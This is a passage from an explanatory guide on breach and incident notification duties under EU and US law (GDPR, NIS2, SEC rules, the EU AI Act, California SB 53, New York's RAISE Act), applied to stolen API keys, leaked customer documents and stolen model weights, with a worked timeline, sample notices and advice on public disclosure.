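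European regulators expect a company to investigate a first report promptly. If it does not, for example because nobody read the warning, they may treat that as a failure to notify.

### Who must report, and by when

The table covers the main duties in the EU and at federal and state level in the US as of December 2026. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Who has to report | Trigger | Clock starts | Deadline |
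|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, to the authority | Whoever decides how and why to use the personal data | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | On becoming aware | 72 hours where feasible |
| GDPR, to the people affected | The same | A likely high risk to them | On becoming aware | Without undue delay |
| GDPR, to the business customer | A company handling personal data on that customer's behalf | Any breach of that data | On becoming aware | Without undue delay |
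| NIS2 | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors, such as energy, health and cloud services | A significant incident | On becoming aware | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report a month later |
| US securities rules | Companies that report to the SEC, the US securities regulator | A material cybersecurity incident | On deciding that it is material | Four business days |
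| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident | On becoming aware | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days for a first report under the code of practice |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | A critical safety incident | On discovery | 15 days; 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of similar models | A critical safety incident | On determining that one occurred | 72 hours |

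US states also have their own laws on personal data breaches, and contracts often set shorter deadlines than any law.

### Personal data in Europe

Article 33 of the GDPR, *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*, sets the 72-hour deadline. The 72 hours start when a company becomes "aware" of the breach, meaning it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. It may investigate briefly first, but it can't put off investigating to delay that start. If it misses the deadline, it has to explain why.

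The GDPR sets no minimum number of records for notification. If an employee pastes one customer's medical letter into the company assistant and an intruder reads the saved conversation, the company could have to notify both the authority and the customer. It might not have to notify either about a theft of $600,000 in model use if the key gave no access to personal data.

These rules may soon loosen under the Digital Omnibus, a package the European Commission proposed in November 2025. According to CMS's *The EU’s digital omnibus*, it would allow 96 hours to notify the authority and require that notice only where the risk to people is high. Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* reports that the EU's data protection authorities supported both changes. They also drafted a common form for breach notices in June 2026.

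The member states agreed their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks with the European Parliament can begin only once Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). In mid-November, *Digitaler Omnibus*, coverage by the German news site netzpolitik.org, still described the GDPR changes as planned. Companies should therefore keep working to the current 72-hour deadline rather than the proposed 96 hours.

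### NIS2 and securities disclosure

NIS2 is an EU directive, so each member state applies it through its own law. An incident is significant under NIS2 if it causes or could cause severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to others. An EU regulation covering cloud and managed service providers, among others, sets the threshold for financial loss at €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. It also treats the theft of trade secrets as a significant incident.

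A covered company might therefore have to report a large enough model bill even if no data leaked. The thefts that Unit 42 handled, with charges of nearly $1 million, would probably exceed the limit. The theft from METR would be harder to classify because the stolen credits were free.

Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* lists NIS2 among six sets of reporting rules that the package would affect. The Commission wants one EU website where a company could report an incident once for all of them. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the member states prefer a national entry point in each country. Until the Commission and the member states settle this, a company may have to send separate reports about the same theft.

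In the US, a company that decides an incident is material must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, as Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident* explains. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company must file within four business days of deciding that the incident is material, and it may not unreasonably delay that decision.

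Loeb & Loeb's *SEC Director of Corporate Finance Issues Guidance on Disclosure of Cybersecurity* adds that a company can voluntarily disclose an incident under a different heading, Item 8.01, before it has decided whether the incident is material. If it later decides that the incident is material, it must still file under Item 1.05, even if it doesn't yet know the impact and has to amend the form later.

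Industry groups want to abolish this duty, and the SEC has published their petition to rescind Item 1.05. In April 2026, SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* also asked the SEC to drop a related rule on describing cybersecurity risks. The duty still appears to be in force, since Equibles' study of Item 1.05 filings, *What Companies Tell Investors After a Cyberattack* (1 December 2026), treats it as a current requirement.

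### Duties on developers of the most capable models

The AI-specific reporting duties apply to a small number of developers. A company that rents a model and has its key stolen has no duty to report under any of the three laws, however the thief uses the key. A developer will rarely have to report the theft of a customer's key, because the laws require a report only when there is serious harm or a breach of the model itself.

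The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A serious incident under the Act involves harm such as a death, serious damage to property or major disruption of critical infrastructure. The voluntary code of practice goes further, treating the theft of a model's weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, with a first report due within five days. According to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026), the Digital Omnibus also amends the AI Act, so developers should check the current text before relying on a summary from 2025.

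California's law is narrower on stolen weights, requiring a developer to report their theft only if it results in death or bodily injury. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives the deadlines of 15 days and 24 hours, although its description of the New York law is out of date.

New York's governor signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that bring the RAISE Act closer to California's law. The main remaining difference is the deadline for reporting an incident, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). A report must give the incident's date, explain why it qualifies, describe it briefly and state whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Members of the public will also be able to report incidents, according to Morrison Foerster's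 *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The state's financial regulator will be able to write further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

### Three cases

Suppose a thief steals a key and runs up a $600,000 bill, and the team has confirmed that the key could only send requests to a public model, not open stored conversations or files. The GDPR requires no notice, and none of the AI laws applies. NIS2 might require notice if the company is in a sector it covers and has to pay the bill. The loss would probably not be material for a large publicly traded company, but it might be for a small one. The company should still tell the provider and its insurer, and perhaps the police.

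If the stolen key could also read customers' documents, the privacy rules matter most, and what they require depends partly on whose documents they are. A company that stores documents on behalf of business customers has to tell those customers without first judging the risk, and the customers then decide whether to notify the authority. Their 72-hour deadline for doing so generally starts when they hear from the company, so waiting two days to tidy the message delays everyone's response.

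The third company loses the weights of a model. If it had fine-tuned a small public model to sort invoices, it would not have to report the loss under the AI laws. It might still have to report it under the GDPR, because the model could repeat personal data from its training files, and under NIS2 if the weights were a trade secret. If it had developed one of the most capable models and signed the EU's code of practice, it would have five days to send its first report to the EU. California would require a report only after an injury or another event specified in its law, and New York's amended law probably works the same way. A publicly traded developer would almost certainly have to tell investors. It would also be wise to warn the government voluntarily, since nobody can revoke a stolen copy.

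### A timeline for the customer documents

In the invented case, the 80,000 documents include contracts with customers' names and bank details, and the company itself decides how to use this data. The dates follow the 2026 calendar.

| Time (UTC) | What the team learns | What it sends |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 17 March, 13:52 | An alert fires | Nothing outside the company |
| 15:05 | The stolen key no longer works | Key ID, dates and addresses to the provider |
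| 18:20 | One day's retrieval records show that the intruder received 410 documents, some with bank details | Nothing yet, but the 72 hours begin |
| Thursday 19 March, 11:00 | Those documents name about 300 people | First notice to the authority; warnings to the 300 people |
| Monday 23 March, 16:00 | The confirmed total is 1,240 documents; two days of logs are missing | Correction to the authority; warnings to more people |
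| Friday 10 April, 12:00 | The remaining checks find nothing new | Final update |

The notification period starts at 18:20 on Tuesday, when the team has clear evidence that the intruder obtained personal data. The notice is due by 18:20 on Friday, and the company sends it in less than 41 hours. If NIS2 also applied and the team judged the incident significant at the same moment, the early warning would be due by 18:20 on Wednesday, before the company sends the first privacy notice.

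The first notice could read as follows.

> On 17 March we found that somebody had used a stolen key to obtain at least 410 documents, which name about 300 people. Some of the documents contain bank details, which could be used for fraud. The earliest use of the key we have found was on 12 March. We are still checking our logs, so these figures may change. We have disabled the key and are warning the people named. Our data protection officer can answer questions at the address below.

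Article 33 of the GDPR requires a notification to the data protection authority to cover what happened, roughly how many people and records are involved, the likely consequences, the company's response and a contact. The company can give estimates and supply missing information in stages. It faces no penalty for reporting an incident that turns out not to be a breach, but failing to report a reportable breach can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

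On Monday, the company corrects itself.

> In our notice of 19 March, we said the intruder had obtained at least 410 documents. The confirmed total is now 1,240. We also gave 12 March as the earliest known use of the key. It was exposed from 3 March, and our logs for 8 and 9 March are missing. We therefore cannot rule out access to the other 78,760 documents.

The correction repeats the old figures so that nobody has to compare two letters to find the changes. It also separates confirmed access from possible access, as the team does when grading evidence. If the company had written in the first notice that "no other documents were affected", it would now have to withdraw a reassurance it had no evidence for.

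The company still has to decide whether to warn the people named in the other 78,760 documents. Under the GDPR, this depends on how likely and how serious the harm is. Warning everyone whose bank details are in the index seems right, because it takes little effort and lets them watch for fraud. People whose documents contain only a work email address probably don't need a warning.

Under the proposed rules, the first notice would be due on Saturday at 18:20 instead of Friday. The bank details would probably still count as a high risk, so the company would have to report either way.

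If the company were listed in the US and its directors decided on Wednesday 25 March that the incident was material, it would have to file by Tuesday 31 March. Its lawyers should compare the filing with the notices already sent, because repeating the outdated figure of 410 documents would mislead investors.

### Going public

A company that has met its legal duties must still decide whether to disclose the incident publicly. Prompt disclosure mainly helps other victims, who could search their own logs if the notice gave the dates, the intruder's IP addresses and the names of the client software. If the same thief were misusing the keys of ten other companies at the average rate of the METR theft, each day of delay would cost those companies about $286,000 in total.

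The industry groups opposed to the SEC's rule argue that companies often disclose too soon. In LexBlog's summary of their case, companies publish incomplete accounts that are less useful to investors and lead to class actions. The groups have a point. After the October breach at LiteLLM, the first explanation of how the intruder got the tokens held up for only a day. But the argument is a much weaker reason to delay telling customers, who can replace a key without knowing how the thief got it.

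A notice can also help attackers if it describes a flaw that others haven't fixed or reveals which activity the company failed to log. The intruder may read it too and switch to new addresses. Publishing the old addresses is still worthwhile because other victims need them to search their past records.

It is usually best to first publish a short notice telling customers what to do. The technical account can wait until the flaw is fixed. The Metabase incident roughly followed this pattern. Cypress (2026), a software testing company that used Metabase internally, first notified affected organisations on 7 August, four days after the customer's report. It then kept a public page of dated updates. Metabase published its explanation of the flaw on 27 August.

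Early notices need careful wording. Cypress wrote that it had found "no evidence of ongoing unauthorized access", which suggested that the intrusion was over but left out what the intruder had taken. A customer reading quickly could easily have missed that omission. Hyperagent put a date and time on its notice about Composio, so customers could tell whether the advice had changed since they last looked.

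METR published its account on 31 August, months after both incidents. It first showed the account to several of the AI companies it works with, which led to minor wording changes. Such a review can catch mistakes and protect confidential details, but it also gives companies with an interest in the story a chance to soften it. METR disclosed the review, so readers can judge for themselves. The delay mattered less than it would have for a supplier, because METR had no customers who needed to replace their keys.
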